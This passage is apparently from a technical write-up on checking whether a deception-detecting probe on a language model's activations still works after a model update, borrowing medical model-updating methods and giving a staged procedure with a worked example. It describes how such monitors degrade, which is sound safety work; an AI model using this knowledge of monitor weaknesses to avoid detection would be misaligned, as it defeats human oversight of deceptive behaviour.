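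Deception labels are also less certain than a medical outcome such as death, which is recorded, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believed. A medical predictor such as age keeps its meaning when the model moves to another hospital, but an activation feature can change its meaning after an update, so the old weights may be much further from correct than those of a medical model. Realignment deals with that problem and has no close counterpart among the standard medical updates.

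An operator can still use the test by treating the old probe's score as one predictor and adding a few others, which in medical terms is an extension. The log-odds that a response is deceptive become

c + a·s + b₁u₁ + … + b_k u_k,

where s is the old probe's score and each u is another number computed from the new model's activations. These could be principal components or the scores of new probes trained on instructed lies, which need no human review. Since rescaling s doesn't change the ranking, the only comparison that matters is between rescaling s and adding the other terms.

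### A staged procedure for 1,000 honest and 50 dishonest examples

Suppose a deception probe caught 75% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate before an update. The operator has since collected 1,000 honest responses from the new model, in the same mix of situations as live traffic. The operator has also verified 50 lies, ten of each of five kinds, all from different prompts. The cut-offs below come from the binomial distribution and would change with other numbers.

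| Stage | Test | Stop if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | Count honest responses at or above the old threshold | – | Keep the threshold for 5–16, reset it for any other count, then go to stage 2 |
| 2. Recall | Score the 50 lies | The probe catches at least 32, and at least four of each kind | Go to stage 3 |
| 3. Repairs without new labels | Score the lies with a realigned probe and a new instructed-pairs probe | One of them meets the stage 2 standard, and fresh lies confirm it | Go to stage 4 |
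| 4. Small correction | Add nine terms to the old score | The correction is significant and catches clearly more lies of unfamiliar kinds | Keep the best earlier probe and go to stage 5 |
| 5. Full refit | Collect more lies and refit | The refit does better on held-out kinds of lie | Keep the simpler probe |

Stage 1 comes first because it needs no examples of lies, and because Shire and Kim found that the threshold often failed while the probe still ranked lies above honest responses. Duan tried realignment before recalibration, but judged both only by AUROC. If the false-positive rate is still 1%, the number of false positives will be between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. Resetting a threshold that still works could make it worse, especially if the operator set the old one on a larger sample.

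**Stage 2** tests the old direction. If the probe still catches 75% of lies, it has only a 3% chance of catching fewer than 32 of 50. If a 35° rotation has cut its recall to 55%, that chance is about 87%. Recall is a better guide here than a fixed limit on AUROC, because the same rotation lowers AUROC only from 0.983 to 0.959, less than half of the 0.05 fall that Duan counts as a big drop.

A separate limit for each kind of lie guards against a failure on one kind that the average hides. If the probe used to catch 75% of every kind, catching three or fewer out of ten would be very unlikely without a real change. Shire and Kim's test for attacks on single categories similarly measures the largest fall in recall in any category, and its alarm level is set using updates known to be clean.

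Fifty lies are few by medical standards. Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005) needed 81 to 106 events to detect a fall in AUROC from 0.83 to 0.73, and they suggest using at least 100 events and 100 non-events (*Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*). Passing stage 2 therefore rules out a severe failure but not a moderate one.

In **Stage 3**, the operator tries the repairs that need no further reviewing. Each candidate needs its own threshold, set on the honest responses. If two candidates each have a true recall of 55%, the chance that at least one catches 32 lies by luck is up to 24%, so the operator should check the winner on another 50 lies before stopping.

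**Stage 4** is the first stage to use the lies for fitting. The operator chooses nine extra terms before looking at the lies. With the old score, these make ten coefficients, or five lies per coefficient, the lowest ratio in the 2017 simulations. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a fit with only c and a, and it must exceed 16.9 to be significant at the 5% level. At that ratio, the medical procedure recommended unnecessary updates 7–8% of the time instead of 5%, so a result just above 16.9 is weak evidence.

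The operator also has to test the correction on lies it was not fitted to. Most of the guidance Binuya and colleagues reviewed prefers resampling to a single split, which would waste scarce cases. The operator can fit the correction on four kinds of lie, test it on the fifth, and repeat this for each kind. Honest responses are plentiful enough to split, with 500 for fitting and 500 for the threshold. Fitting on 500 honest responses instead of 1,000 makes the sample equivalent to about 182 balanced labels instead of 190.

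Stage 5 begins with collecting data, because 50 lies can't support a full refit. For a 35° error, the break-even under the simple model is about 1,020 lies with 10,000 honest examples, or roughly 45 hours of review at the earlier rate of two minutes per apparent lie. That figure assumes the refit has to learn all 4,096 directions, so fewer lies may be enough. The operator should therefore refit at intervals, such as after 100, 200 and 400 lies, and stop collecting if recall on held-out kinds of lies levels off.

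In a hypothetical example, 24 of the 1,000 honest responses reach the old threshold, so the operator resets it. The old probe then catches 28 of the 50 lies. Neither the realigned probe, which catches 27, nor the new instructed-pairs probe, which catches 25, improves on this. The nine-term correction has a test statistic of 31 and catches 36 lies when tested on unfamiliar kinds, including ten that the old probe missed, but it misses two that the old probe caught. A gap at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time, so the operator adopts the correction. If the correction had caught only 29 lies, the operator would have done better to keep the old direction with its new threshold, which has a recall of about 56%, until more lies were available.
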